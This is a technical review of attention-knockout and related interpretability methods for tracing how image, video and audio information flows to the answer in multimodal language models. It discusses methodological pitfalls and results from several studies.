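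Changes in attention are more informative than its level. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, gave models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. They subtracted each segment's average attention over all steps and samples, which removes most of the constant attention that a sink receives. The remaining attention followed the task, with attention to the image peaking at the name of the fruit and attention to the puzzle peaking at the number.

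Blocking attention to an input tests whether the model relies on it. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, hiding the image while the model produced the fruit's name cut accuracy in naming the fruit from 65% to 15%. Hiding it during the preceding words, "the fruit in the image is", did not reduce accuracy. The first token of the prompt had one of the highest raw weights, around 0.3 in one example, yet blocking it throughout did not reduce accuracy either. Attention to the image also stayed high for one step after the name, even though the model no longer needed the image, because the name had become its latest input.

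A single-letter answer has only one generation step, but the researcher can instead subtract the average attention over prompts at each layer. This should remove most of any jump that occurs in every prompt, as jumps caused by attention sinks tend to. The researcher could then see, for example, whether attention follows the matching photograph when it moves from first to fourth place.

The choice of which token's attention to read matters just as much. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how strongly they attended to the relevant image region. Changing only the tokens from which they read attention replaced about half of the top 100 heads, whereas two random halves of the same data shared at least 96 of their top 100. They then blocked each set of heads from attending to the image. Sets chosen by the last token's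 attention were no more necessary for the right answer than random heads from the same layers, while sets chosen by the question tokens' attention were more necessary than random ones. This would be expected if the question tokens collect the visual content first, in which case a chart of the last token's attention omits the step where the model reads the image.

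## Blocking attention between segments

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the link between two segments by blocking attention between them and checking whether the answer gets worse. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called attention knockout, for text models in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models, prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked attention from the last token to either the subject (Beats Music) or the other words. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right word by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%, mostly in earlier layers. The method therefore shows both whether a link matters and roughly which layers it matters in.

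Geva and colleagues blocked attention links into the last token. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to images and to links between other segments, such as those from the image to the question. They worked with LLaVA models and single images.

### The procedure

The researcher chooses a source segment $S$, a target segment $T$ that may be reading from it, and a set $W$ of neighbouring layers. In those layers, every head gets the same change to its mask:

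$$M^{\ell}_{ij}=-\infty\quad\text{for all } i\in T,\; j\in S,\; \ell\in W$$

Here $i$ is the token that reads and $j$ is the token it reads from. All other links stay open. The model then processes the same prompt again, and the researcher compares the new probability of its original answer with the old one:

$$\Delta p=\frac{p_{\text{knockout}}-p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose a question token's attention weights are 0.5 on an image, 0.3 on the system prompt and 0.2 on the question itself. Blocking the image redistributes its weight proportionally to the other two, so the weights become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If blocking the image for all question tokens lowers the probability of the answer from 0.80 to 0.60, $\Delta p$ is −0.20/0.80, or −25%.

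The researcher repeats this with the window centred on each layer in turn and plots $\Delta p$ against the central layer. A dip marks the layers where the answer depends on the link. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B has 36 layers, so one curve takes 36 modified runs per prompt plus an unmodified one, and the ten links between the five segments of the instrument prompt take 360 modified runs. This is practical for small models. Suharitdamrong and colleagues report about 15 minutes on a single GPU for a typical knockout on interleaved prompts.

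The direction of a block is easy to get wrong, partly because papers use the terms differently. Geva and colleagues call the reading token the source, while most later papers call it the target. Zhang and colleagues print a formula with the two indices reversed. Taken literally, it would stop image tokens from attending to the question, which the causal mask already prevents. A program with this error would return a change of exactly zero at every layer, which would look like evidence that the link does not matter. Zhang and colleagues measured large drops, so their code can't have had the error.

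*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) applies knockout to an encoder model and reports two useful checks. With nothing blocked, the modified program's raw output scores differed from the original's by at most 0.00006 on 48 items, and every head's attention weights still summed to one.

For answers longer than one token, the researcher needs to change the mask during generation as well as while the model processes the prompt. Otherwise, the generated tokens can still attend to the source. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore treats blocking during generation as a separate experiment.

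### How many layers to block at once

Blocking attention in a single layer often has little effect, because content that arrived earlier is still in the token's hidden state and content that has not arrived can come through a later layer. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues saw no significant change when they blocked attention to the words other than the subject in one layer at a time, but blocking wider windows of layers caused large drops.

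Wider windows have their own problem. Suppose that any one of layers 14 to 18 can copy an image's content into the question. The answer then suffers only when the window covers all five:

| Window width | Central layers that show a dip |
|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | None |
| 5 | 16 |
| 7 | 15 to 17 |
| 11 | 13 to 19 |
| 15 | 11 to 21 |

The narrowest windows miss the link, and the widest makes a transfer within five layers look as if it took eleven.

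Suharitdamrong and colleagues found both effects when they tried windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on questions about who is speaking in a video. Windows of one and three layers gave shallow, noisy dips. With eleven layers, the dip for the link from the question to the last token was so broad that they could not see where it ended. Windows of seven and nine layers both worked well. They chose seven because it showed the end of the dip more clearly, and because nine layers would be almost a third of the 28 in their larger model.

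Zhang and colleagues used a nine-layer window in a 40-layer LLaVA model. In their supplement, they report tests with windows of 1 to 15 layers. The same links mattered at every width, but as the window grew, two separate dips for the link from the image to the question merged into one. The size of the drop also depended on the window. Blocking the last token's attention to the question lowered the answer's probability by about 2% with a one-layer window and by more than 50% with a 15-layer window. Drop sizes from different studies are therefore a poor guide to which model relies more on a link, unless the windows cover a similar share of the layers.

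### Reading falls and rises

The right answer's probability can fall without the model moving towards another answer. Suppose the right letter has a probability of 0.80 and its closest rival 0.10. If blocking attention reduces these to 0.40 and 0.05, $\Delta p$ is −50%, but the right letter is still eight times as likely as its rival. The lost probability has gone to other tokens, perhaps words like "The" that would start a full sentence. If the probabilities had instead changed to 0.40 and 0.50, $\Delta p$ would be the same, but the model would have changed its answer.

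Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, use a measure that separates these cases. They gave models a picture and a text that supported different answers, with an instruction saying which to follow. They then rescaled the probabilities of the two competing answers to add up to one, both before the block ($P$) and after it ($\tilde P$), and calculated

$$I=\text{sign}\big[\tilde P(\text{right})-P(\text{right})\big]\; D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,\tilde P)$$

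The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The sign shows whether the change favoured the right answer. In the example, the measure is zero for the first block and clearly negative for the second. If the answers are option letters, the researcher could rescale over all four in the same way.

Relative changes can also mislead when averaged. If the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.80 on one prompt and falls from 0.80 to 0.40 on another, the relative changes are +100% and −50%. Their average is +25%, even though the average probability has not changed, so it helps to report accuracy or the absolute change as well.

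If blocking a link raises an answer's probability, the link may have been carrying content that favoured a different answer. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues stopped the last token from reading the letters of the wrong options, the probability of the right letter rose, and they concluded that the options compete. But blocking also rescales the remaining attention weights, which can raise the probability too. If the last token gives 0.4 of its attention to the right letter, 0.3 to the wrong ones and 0.3 to everything else, blocking the wrong letters raises the right letter's weight to 0.57. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could set the value vectors of the wrong letters to zero, which removes their content without changing the other weights.

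Rises are hard to see in prompts that the model already answers correctly. From a starting probability of 0.80, the largest possible rise is 25%, while a fall can reach 100%. To find links that do harm, it is better to include prompts that the model gets wrong. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, did this with questions about one image among five irrelevant ones. In Qwen2.5-VL, they compared two blocks in layers 9 to 17:

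| Block | Errors caused by the extra images that it repaired | Correct answers that it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Text can't read the irrelevant images | 47% | 5% |
| Images can't read what comes before them | 10% | 57% |

Both columns are necessary because the groups differ in size. Suppose a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly and the extra images caused all 30 errors. The block on text would correct about 14 of the wrong answers and make three or four of the right ones wrong. The block between images would correct three and make 40 wrong.

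The comparison is good evidence that irrelevant content often does its damage through the text, a path that stays open when attention is blocked only between images. The 57% is harder to interpret. As Huynh and colleagues describe that block, it stops image tokens from attending to anything before them, which may include the attention sink at the start of the prompt. Some of the damage could come from losing the sink rather than the other images.

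### From single links to a route

Showing that information follows a route such as Candidates → Reference → Last takes more evidence than a drop in the answer's probability when each of the two links is blocked. In the instrument prompt, the model has to know what the recording sounds like, so blocking the last token from attending to the recording could lower that probability even if the recording's tokens held no information about the photographs.

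The order of the dips helps support this route, because content has to enter the reference before it can pass from there to the last token. The researcher should also test the links that could bypass the reference, which are the direct one from the candidates to the last token and those through the question and the option letters. If these links matter too, the content takes several routes.

If either of two links is enough, blocking each one separately has no effect, and only blocking both shows that the model needs at least one of them. Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested for this in videos with sound. Blocking the last token from reading either the video or the audio had changed little, so they blocked both together in case one was substituting for the other. The change was still close to zero, whereas blocking the question from reading both caused large drops. The number of pairs grows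 quickly, with ten links forming 45 pairs, so researchers usually test only those that seem most likely to substitute for each other.

### Paths through special tokens

If a block covers only the segments themselves, marker tokens outside them can still carry content between them, and a marker's position determines which content it can carry. In Qwen2.5-VL, special tokens mark the start and end of each image. The end marker comes after the image tokens, so it can read all of them. Blocking only Image → Question therefore leaves the path Image → End marker → Question open. The start marker comes before its image, so it can't carry that image's content, but it can carry content from earlier images.

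*Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (2026) compared attention maps with and without the image markers and concluded that the markers are critical for keeping images distinct. This is a reason to test whether the markers also carry an image's content to the question, though it doesn't prove that they do. In an interleaved prompt, a researcher can block both the question and the markers from attending to the image, and check whether performance drops more than when only the question is blocked.

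### Renormalised attention and unusual states

Removing a segment from attention also strengthens whatever remains. Let $a$ be the total weight on the blocked tokens, $v$ the weighted average of their value vectors and $r$ that of all the other tokens. The head's output changes from $av+(1-a)r$ to $r$, a difference of

$$r-\big[av+(1-a)r\big]=a(r-v)$$

Blocking attention to an attention sink with $a=0.9$ and $v$ close to zero increases the output from about $0.1r$ to $r$, although the sink contributed almost nothing to it. Setting the sink's value vector to zero would change the output only by $-av$, which is close to zero.

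*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared both interventions on the first token in a robot-control model. Blocking attention disturbed the output of the attention layers about twice as much on average as removing the token's value (5.67 against 2.96). Yet blocking changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting situations tested, so a larger disturbance inside the network does not necessarily change the result more.

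In the text models, blocking the first token substantially affected the measurements. The 60% drop that Geva and colleagues found after blocking the subject shrank to 40% when the last token could still attend to the first. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking the words other than the subject lowered the probability by about 20%, but by less than 5% when the first token stayed visible, so most of the apparent effect in those layers came from blocking the first token. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) keeps the first token visible in its blocking experiments so that the model keeps working fairly normally.

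The first token in an interleaved prompt usually belongs to the system prompt, so blocking attention to a photograph doesn't block attention to that token. But the photograph may contain attention sinks too. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test of the link from image to question after excluding patches with unusually large vectors, which averaged 3.3 of the 576 patches per image. They found the same pattern, so such patches are unlikely to explain their results.

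More generally, interventions can put a model in states it never encountered in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that replacing activations with zeros or random noise can push a model far from its normal operation, while replacing them with an average over other inputs, or with activations from a different input, keeps it closer. Knockout also creates an unusual situation, in which some tokens can attend to an image that others can't. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) concedes that any change in probability might come from this unusual situation, but argues that effects confined to particular layers suggest missing information is the cause. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the strength of attention sinks also varies from layer to layer.

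Blocking attention from comparable tokens is a better control. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the words that told the model which source to follow with nearby words about the format of the answer. Blocking attention from the first group to the picture or text harmed performance much more than blocking it from the second, even when the two groups swapped positions. General disruption would probably have affected both similarly.

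They also asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe pictures in free text while a misleading text was present. Blocking the instruction's attention to the picture in just three layers lowered METEOR, a score for how well a description matches human ones, from 20.0 to 2.3. Blocking the generated words' attention to the picture had no effect. The instruction clearly matters here, but the score is so low that it would be worth checking whether the model described the wrong thing or stopped writing sensible descriptions.

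With these controls in place, a dip is good evidence that blocking a particular link in particular layers makes the answer worse. It does not show what content the link carries, and a flat curve does not prove that the model normally leaves the link unused. Salazar and colleagues point out that a model may switch to another route when its usual one is blocked, so knockout can show what a model can do without showing what it ordinarily does. To see which route carries the content in an undisturbed run, a researcher has to leave the links open and change what passes through them.

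## The route found with one image, video or audio-visual clip

When a prompt has a single input, knockout studies mostly agree that information flows from the image or video to the text after it, and from there to the last token. Most of the studies that disagree use tasks that call for a different kind of answer, or models that were trained differently.

### One image

Zhang and colleagues traced the route in four LLaVA models that share an image encoder but differ in size, language model or image resolution. They used six types of question about photographs, with about 920 questions per type. In the largest model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking each link had these effects:

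- **Question → Last:** The answer's probability fell in the middle layers, by up to about 30% for questions like "wood or metal?".
- **Image → Last:** There was little effect, except for a slight drop on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?".
- **Image → Question:** There were two dips. The first, in layers 0 to 4, averaged about 60%. The second, around layer 10, averaged about 21% for four types of question and was smaller for the other two.

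Blocking the first step of the route did more damage than blocking the second. Each window covered at most nine of the model's 40 layers, so with the second step blocked, the last token could still get information from the question in the other layers.

To find out what information moved at each stage, Zhang and colleagues separated the image patches showing objects relevant to the question from the rest of the image. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first dip, and blocking the object patches caused most of the second. They conclude that general information about the scene reaches the question first, followed by the details needed to answer it.

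The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first. The patches outside the objects probably outnumber those inside, so blocking them removes more of the input, and a disturbance in the lowest layers affects every later layer. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B also showed less transfer from the rest of the image at the first stage. Blocking equal numbers of patches from both groups would be a fairer comparison.

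Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which word the model would predict from that state. At the last token, the probability of the right answer in lower case ("wood") rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers. It then fell as the probability of the capitalised form ("Wood") rose. The answer was apparently determined by the middle of the network, and later layers served partly to capitalise it.

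### Measuring where the information is

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, reached a similar conclusion by a statistical method. At each layer of two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models, they averaged the hidden states of the image tokens into one vector, $X_V$, and those of the question tokens into another, $X_L$. They then estimated how much the two vectors reveal about the answer $Y$, and split this information into four parts:

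$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S$$

$R$ is information that both vectors contain, $U_V$ is found only in the image vector, and $U_L$ only in the question vector. $S$, called synergy, is available only from the two together. Suppose a picture shows a cat or a dog, and the question is "Is this a cat?" or "Is this a dog?", with all four combinations equally likely. Neither the picture nor the question alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it, so all the information is synergy.

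The information unique to the image tokens peaked in early layers and then declined, while the information unique to the question tokens rose sharply in late layers. The turning points came around layers 18 to 20 of 32. At the final layer, about 82% of the information was unique to the question tokens, about 6% was unique to the image tokens and under 2% was synergy, which leaves roughly 10% shared. When Wu and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the image tokens to the question tokens, more information remained unique to the image tokens, as expected if the information takes the text-mediated route.

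By the point where the 82% is measured, the question tokens also contain what they have read from the image, so the figure does not mean that the model answers mostly from the wording of the question. The final share is also weak evidence about the route, since no later layer reads the image tokens, and the timing of the shift is more informative.

The exact values may also be inaccurate. Averaging 576 image tokens can hide an object that covers a dozen of them. The estimate may also miss some of the information that depends on image and question together. Measured synergy was small throughout the network, even though the question tokens hold little image information in the earliest layers and many answers should depend on combining the two.

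### One video

A video adds a step because the model often has to compare frames. To study this, Kim and colleagues took LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model trained on single images, and trained it further on questions about videos. Each video consisted of eight frames of 144 tokens. They then prevented frames from reading earlier frames in the first half of the layers, using only questions that the model had answered correctly:

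| Task | Options | Drop in accuracy | Drop expected from pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an action from its opposite | 2 | 24.1% | 50% |
| Order of actions | 2 | 20.2% | 50% |
| Order of scenes | 2 | 18.0% | 50% |
| Direction of movement | 4 | 44.8% | 75% |
| Counting moving objects | 4 | 60.8% | 75% |

The last column, added here for comparison, assumes that the model picks evenly among the options. Blocking links between frames removed about a third to four-fifths of the model's performance above that level. Some answers became the opposite of the truth, such as saying that a sphere moved left when it moved right. The same kind of block had little effect on the original image model, so the extra training seems to have taught the model to combine frames this way.

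After this step, the route resembled the one for images. Information moved from the video to the question and its options in early to middle layers, then from these to the last token in middle to late layers. Most of what the last token received came from the correct option. In tasks about actions and scenes, the video information mainly went straight to that option, whose words described what to look for. In tasks about movement and counting, it went first to the rest of the question, which named the object to follow, and then to the option.

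Kim and colleagues also tested whether this route is enough by itself. They kept the attention links between frames roughly in layers 6 to 15, the links from the video to the question in layers 6 to 20, and the links from the question to the last token in layers 16 to 25. They removed the direct link from the video to the last token in every layer. With 42% of its attention links left, the model scored 51.2% on the TVBench benchmark, compared with 51.5% with all its links. When the 42% were chosen at random, it scored 40.1%.

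Random removal is a weak comparison because it also cuts links that any route would need. Kim and colleagues also chose the layers using tasks from TVBench itself. But with the same settings, accuracy on longer videos from another benchmark, LongVideoBench, fell only from 46.1% to 45.5%. This is good evidence that the model can answer multiple-choice questions without the direct route.

The route looked much the same when the model answered wrongly. In a task about opposite actions, content reached wrong options in the same layers where it reaches correct ones. When Kim and colleagues blocked links between frames, some errors became less likely and others more likely. They infer that the model had misunderstood the video before information passed to the text, and that the transfer itself worked normally.

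### One video with sound

Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied whether information from sound takes the same route. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni 3B questions that link a moment in one modality to an answer in the other, such as which words a man speaks right before he changes into a red jacket.

Again, the input tokens exchanged information with each other first, in early to middle layers. Links between frames mattered for almost every task. Even finding the quietest speaker depended on them, because the answers described people by their appearance. Links between different parts of the audio mattered little, probably because the audio encoder had already combined them. Links between audio and frames mattered mainly for identifying spoken words and deciding whether someone spoke.

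Most of that exchange went from video to audio. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that this is because each chunk's frames come before its sound, so information can't pass from that sound to those frames. Reversing the order within each chunk would test this explanation.

Information then moved from both inputs to the question tokens in the middle layers, and from the question tokens to the last token in the late layers. How much each input contributed depended on the task. On the two speech tasks just mentioned, the model used both video and audio. On the other three categories, including the one about how people speak, it relied mainly on video. On VideoMME, a benchmark whose questions the model can mostly answer from the picture, almost all the information came from the video.

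The measured shares show what this model used, which may differ from what the task needs. Finding the quietest speaker requires audio, for example, yet audio contributed little on that task. The model may have been guessing or relying on visual hints. At its overall accuracy of 42%, the know-or-guess calculation used earlier implies that about 46% of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

The same route appeared in the 7-billion-parameter version and in both sizes of another model, Video-SALMONN2 Plus. Halving the frame rate weakened the video's contribution without moving it to other layers. In the task of identifying spoken words, the drop from blocking Video → Question shrank from about 10% to 4.2%.

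Suharitdamrong and colleagues found the two branches within the question, one leading straight to the correct option and the other leading there through the rest of the question. Information took both branches in four of the five question categories, but only the direct one in questions about how people speak. The last token received information from the correct option and almost none directly from the rest of the question or the wrong options.

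The segment that collects the information is called the correct option letter, but it probably includes the words after the letter too. In an option such as "B. Good at games", the letter comes first, so the causal mask blocks information from the description from reaching it. Without that description, the letter's position lacks the information needed to determine whether the option fits the video.

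If the route is complete by a certain layer, the model should be able to answer without the earlier tokens from then on. Suharitdamrong and colleagues therefore deleted the video and audio tokens after layer 26 of 36, and the question text, except for the answer options, after layer 29. On 1,047 questions from WorldSense, another audio-visual benchmark, accuracy was 46.2% with the deletions and 45.8% without, a difference of five questions. This test included questions that the model got wrong, so it avoids the selection problem of the knockout experiments. Prompt processing time fell by only about 9%, because most layers still processed every token.

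### Answers that the prompt does not contain

The options in a multiple-choice question are an obvious place for visual content to collect. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) instead asked LLaVA-1.5 questions without listed answers, such as "What is on the bed?", and found that information about the object passed directly from the image to the last token.

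The first test was to replace some image tokens with an average token and see which ones mattered. Replacing the tokens for the object and those immediately around it made 87% of the correct answers wrong. Replacing 40 random tokens changed none of them, and replacing the few tokens with unusually large vectors changed 3%. For this task, the information was therefore mostly in the tokens at the object's location, and the large-vector tokens, which may carry a summary of the image, contributed little.

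Neo and colleagues then blocked the last token from reading the object and its neighbours. Performance fell to 82% of normal when they did this in layers 15 to 24, and to 67% when they did it in all layers. The direct route therefore mattered, but the model kept most of its performance without it. They did not block the question from reading the object, so the question text may have passed the object's content to the last token. They had also started the model's reply with "It is a", so the words "It" and "is" could have done the same.

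Kim and colleagues saw a similar change when they removed the options from their video questions and asked the model to complete sentences like "The gray cube moves to the". Information then collected mainly at the last token, which received it from the video both directly and through the question. In longer replies, some of the information collected at the verbs the model had already written. With each new verb, the last token relied more on the reply so far and less on the video and question.

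These results suggest that visual information collects in text that describes a possible answer, and that when there is no such text, more of it passes directly from the visual tokens to the last token. One exception is that Zhang and colleagues found no clear direct route for questions about what two objects have in common, even though those questions did not list any answers either.

### Long answers and captions

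Measuring a knockout's effect on a long answer is harder because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, give an example with 125 tokens, the average length of the answers in one of their datasets. If a block lowers each token's probability by 5%, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.84%. Almost any intervention would therefore look devastating. They solve this by taking the root that corresponds to the length $L$ of the answer:

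$$\Delta=\frac{\hat p^{\,1/L}-p^{\,1/L}}{p^{\,1/L}}$$

Here $p$ is the answer's probability before the block and $\hat p$ is its probability afterwards. In the example, $\Delta$ is −5% regardless of the answer's length.

This measure can hide a large effect on one important word. If a block cuts the probability of a single token by 90% and leaves the other 124 unchanged, $\Delta$ is only −1.8%. Saporita and colleagues therefore also examined individual words and found that words for spatial, temporal or procedural relations depended strongly on the image, while articles, pronouns and prepositions did not.

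They applied the method to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama 3.2-Vision, which processes images through separate cross-attention layers. All three combined image and text mostly in early to middle layers, though the details varied between models and tasks. When the models wrote captions or answered questions about text in a picture, they also took information directly from the image. When they reasoned about a chart step by step, they used the image throughout but took the final answer mainly from what they had written. Zhang and colleagues also used LLaVA-1.5-13B as their main model, so a difference in architecture can't fully explain the direct route.

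Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge the idea of an early transfer in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* They used Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, as Suharitdamrong and colleagues did, but asked it to describe the picture or the sound. Half of their 500 clips had the soundtrack of another video. The swapped soundtracks matter because the model can often infer the sound of an ordinary clip from the picture, so blocking the audio in those clips reduced the quality of sound descriptions by only about 10%.

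In the mismatched clips, Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the words of the reply from using information from the video or the audio, and had a language model grade the descriptions. Blocking the video began to harm descriptions of the picture around layer 15 and lowered their scores by about 40% in the final layers. Blocking the audio lowered the scores for descriptions of the sound by up to 50%, mostly in the final layers. Blocking the video in those layers greatly improved descriptions of the sound, almost to the level of ordinary clips. They conclude that both inputs reach the text mainly in deep layers, where the picture suppresses the sound.

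The model seemed to recognise many of the sounds. Selvakumar and colleagues applied the logit lens to the audio tokens and found words for the right sounds, such as "keyboard", often in Chinese. The same grader scored these words as capturing 61% of the audible content in mismatched clips, compared with 23% for the captions. These figures are not quite comparable, because any correct word among the many decoded counts towards the first. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the failure occurs after the model has recognised the sound.

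Suharitdamrong and colleagues suspect that attention sinks explain the deep-layer result, but in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B they found visual sinks only at layer 31. Sinks that deep can't explain why Selvakumar and colleagues saw attention to video rise from about layer 15, or why blocking that attention began to do harm at around the same depth.

Visual sink tokens could, however, account for some of the improvement in sound descriptions when the video was blocked in the final layers. Suppose 0.3 of a word's attention goes to visual sinks, 0.1 to the audio and 0.6 to everything else. Blocking the video raises the audio's weight to about 0.14, even if the sinks carry no content. But this would not explain why blocking the audio did so much harm. Blocking only the sink tokens and grading the captions again would show how much of the improvement is due to them.

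The two studies may have found different routes because they used different tasks. A multiple-choice question specifies what to look for before the model answers, whereas "describe what you hear" gives the prompt's text little to collect, and each new word of a caption may need different evidence. Selvakumar and colleagues also did not block the prompt's text from reading the video and audio, so they could not measure how much content had already moved into that text. Their result shows that captions depend on late reading, but it does not rule out early transfer.

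### Models trained on images and text from the start

All the models so far began as text models that later training adapted to images. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, compared several such models with two that had learned to read and generate both images and text from the beginning, Chameleon and Emu3. In all of them a marker token follows the image. Serra and colleagues blocked the text from reading either this marker or the image's other tokens, and scored the captions that the models wrote for photographs:

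| Model | No block | Text can't read the end marker | Text can't read the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, nearly all the image information needed for captions passed through one marker token. In LLaVA, the marker was unnecessary, and the text relied on the image tokens themselves. Emu3 was in between. On a set of questions about images, it scored 0.57 normally, 0.48 with the marker blocked and 0.42 with the image tokens blocked.

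Serra and colleagues also replaced the marker's hidden state with one from a picture of a different animal. Chameleon then gave the other animal's name a higher probability in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%, while LLaVA still identified the animal in the original picture. In Chameleon's middle and later layers, the last image token received 66% to 86% of the text's attention to the image, more than the marker, but its hidden state contained almost no information about which animal was shown.

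Serra and colleagues suggest three causes for the bottleneck: learning to generate images, training from scratch on both text and images, and using an image encoder that captures local detail rather than meaning. Two other models they studied, Janus and VILA-U, also generate images but started from text models, and they spread visual content over many tokens as LLaVA does, so generating images is not enough to produce the bottleneck. The comparison can't separate the other two causes, because Chameleon and Emu3 have both.

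Further training can also change the bottleneck, even when the architecture stays the same. Serra and colleagues trained a model further while hiding the end marker from the text, and it learned to pass visual content through other tokens. Its performance without the marker approached its normal level, whereas ordinary further training left it dependent on the marker. Two models with the same layers and causal mask can therefore use different routes, so researchers have to measure the route again after substantial new training.

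## What changes with several interleaved items

With a single image or clip, content mostly collects in the text that follows it. Suharitdamrong and colleagues used the same knockout method on prompts with four candidates and one reference, and found that almost no content from the candidates reached the question text. The candidates' content went instead to the reference, itself a sound or a picture, and to the answer options.

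### The matching task

The prompts come from AV-Odyssey, a benchmark of 4,555 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AV-Odyssey Bench*. For tasks such as matching a call to a bird, they took recordings from public datasets, collected pictures from the internet, generated the questions automatically and had people remove the poor ones. They also filtered out questions that a vision-only or audio-only model could easily answer. Each answer letter is correct in about a quarter of the questions.

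Suharitdamrong and colleagues selected seven tasks in which the model matches one reference to four candidates of the other kind:

| Task | Samples | Share with a sound as reference | Samples in the order candidates, question, reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument Recognition | 200 | 49% | 46 |
| Animal Recognition | 200 | 50% | 200 |
| Material Recognition | 200 | 100% | 151 |
| Hazard Recognition | 108 | 100% | 97 |
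| Action Recognition | 196 | 100% | 196 |
| Music Genre Classification | 200 | 52% | 164 |
| Film and Music Matching | 200 | 100% | 147 |
| Total | 1,304 | 77% | 1,001 |

The main analysis uses only the 1,001 prompts in the last column. The researchers kept those that Qwen2.5-Omni 3B answered correctly, blocked one link at a time in windows of seven layers, and averaged the results over the tasks.

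### Which links matter

| Blocked link | Effect on the right letter's probability | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Between candidates | Falls | Middle layers |
| Candidates → Question | Almost none | |
| Candidates → Reference | Falls | Middle layers |
| Question → Reference | Falls | Middle layers |
| Correct candidate → Correct option | Falls | Middle layers |
| Wrong candidates → Correct option | Falls slightly | Middle layers |
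| Reference → Correct option | Falls slightly | Middle layers |
| Question → Correct option | Almost none | |
| Candidates → Last | Almost none | |
| Question → Last | Almost none | |
| Reference → Last | Falls | Late layers |
| Correct option → Last | Falls | Late layers |
| Wrong options → Last | Rises | Late layers |

The causal mask leaves eight possible routes for the candidates' content. Only three of them consist entirely of links that mattered:

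- Candidates → Reference → Last
- Candidates → Option letters → Last
- Candidates → Reference → Option letters → Last

Suharitdamrong and colleagues describe two parallel paths, one through the reference and one through the option letters, which meet only at the last token. They write the first as Candidates + Question → Reference → Last, because information from the question also flows into the reference. They leave out the route that passes through both the reference and the options. Blocking Reference → Correct option has a small effect, which suggests that some content takes this route.

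The finding about the question is limited because the segment labeled "question" is often only a fragment. In the published example with four instruments, the photographs stand in the middle of the sentence. The words before them ask which instrument is meant, and the words after them are "do you think best matches audio". Only the later words are labeled as the question, and the earlier ones are left out of the analysis. The fragment names nothing visible, so a complete question after the photographs might collect more visual content. None of the reported blocks stops information in the opening words from reaching the candidates. The conclusion that the question's content reaches the answer only through the reference therefore applies just to the fragment.

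The researchers report the same pattern in each task, whether the references are sounds or pictures, so the reference does not collect content merely because it is a sound. They also report it for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They tested Video-SALMONN2 Plus only on videos with sound, so the evidence on interleaved prompts comes from two sizes of one model.

The study gives no error bars, on the grounds that the model's output is deterministic and each experiment ran once on the full dataset. But a different set of prompts would give different averages. If the effect of a block varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and 400 of the 1,001 prompts passed the filter, the overall average would have a standard error of 1.5 points, which is small enough to trust a large dip. With the same spread, if the model solved 40% of the 46 instrument prompts,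 about nine would remain for each kind of reference, and the standard error would be 10 points. The results for single tasks and the small effects in the table are therefore much less certain than the large average effects.

### Why the answer needs both routes

Although the two routes are parallel, neither can deliver the answer without the other. In the instrument example, A stands for the second image, B for the fourth, C for the third and D for the first. Suppose the recording is of a violin and the third photograph shows one. The reference's tokens can represent that the third image matches, but they come before the options, so they can't represent that its letter is C. The words "third image" in option C can take in content from the third photograph, but without the reference, that content doesn't show whether the photograph matches the sound.

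More formally, let $m$ be the place of the matching candidate, $\pi$ the assignment of letters to places, and $y=\pi(m)$ the right letter. If $m$ and $\pi$ are random and independent,

$$I(y;m)=0,\qquad I(y;\pi)=0,\qquad I(y;m,\pi)=2\text{ bits}$$

Neither the matching place nor the list of letters alone gives any information about the answer, but together they determine it. This is synergy in the sense Wu, Zhang and Zhou used for images and questions. The most likely reading of the two routes is therefore that the reference mainly carries which candidate matches, the options mainly carry which letter belongs to which candidate, and the last token combines them. Swapping the letters of two options and changing nothing else would test this, because the reference's hidden states would stay the same and the answer should change.

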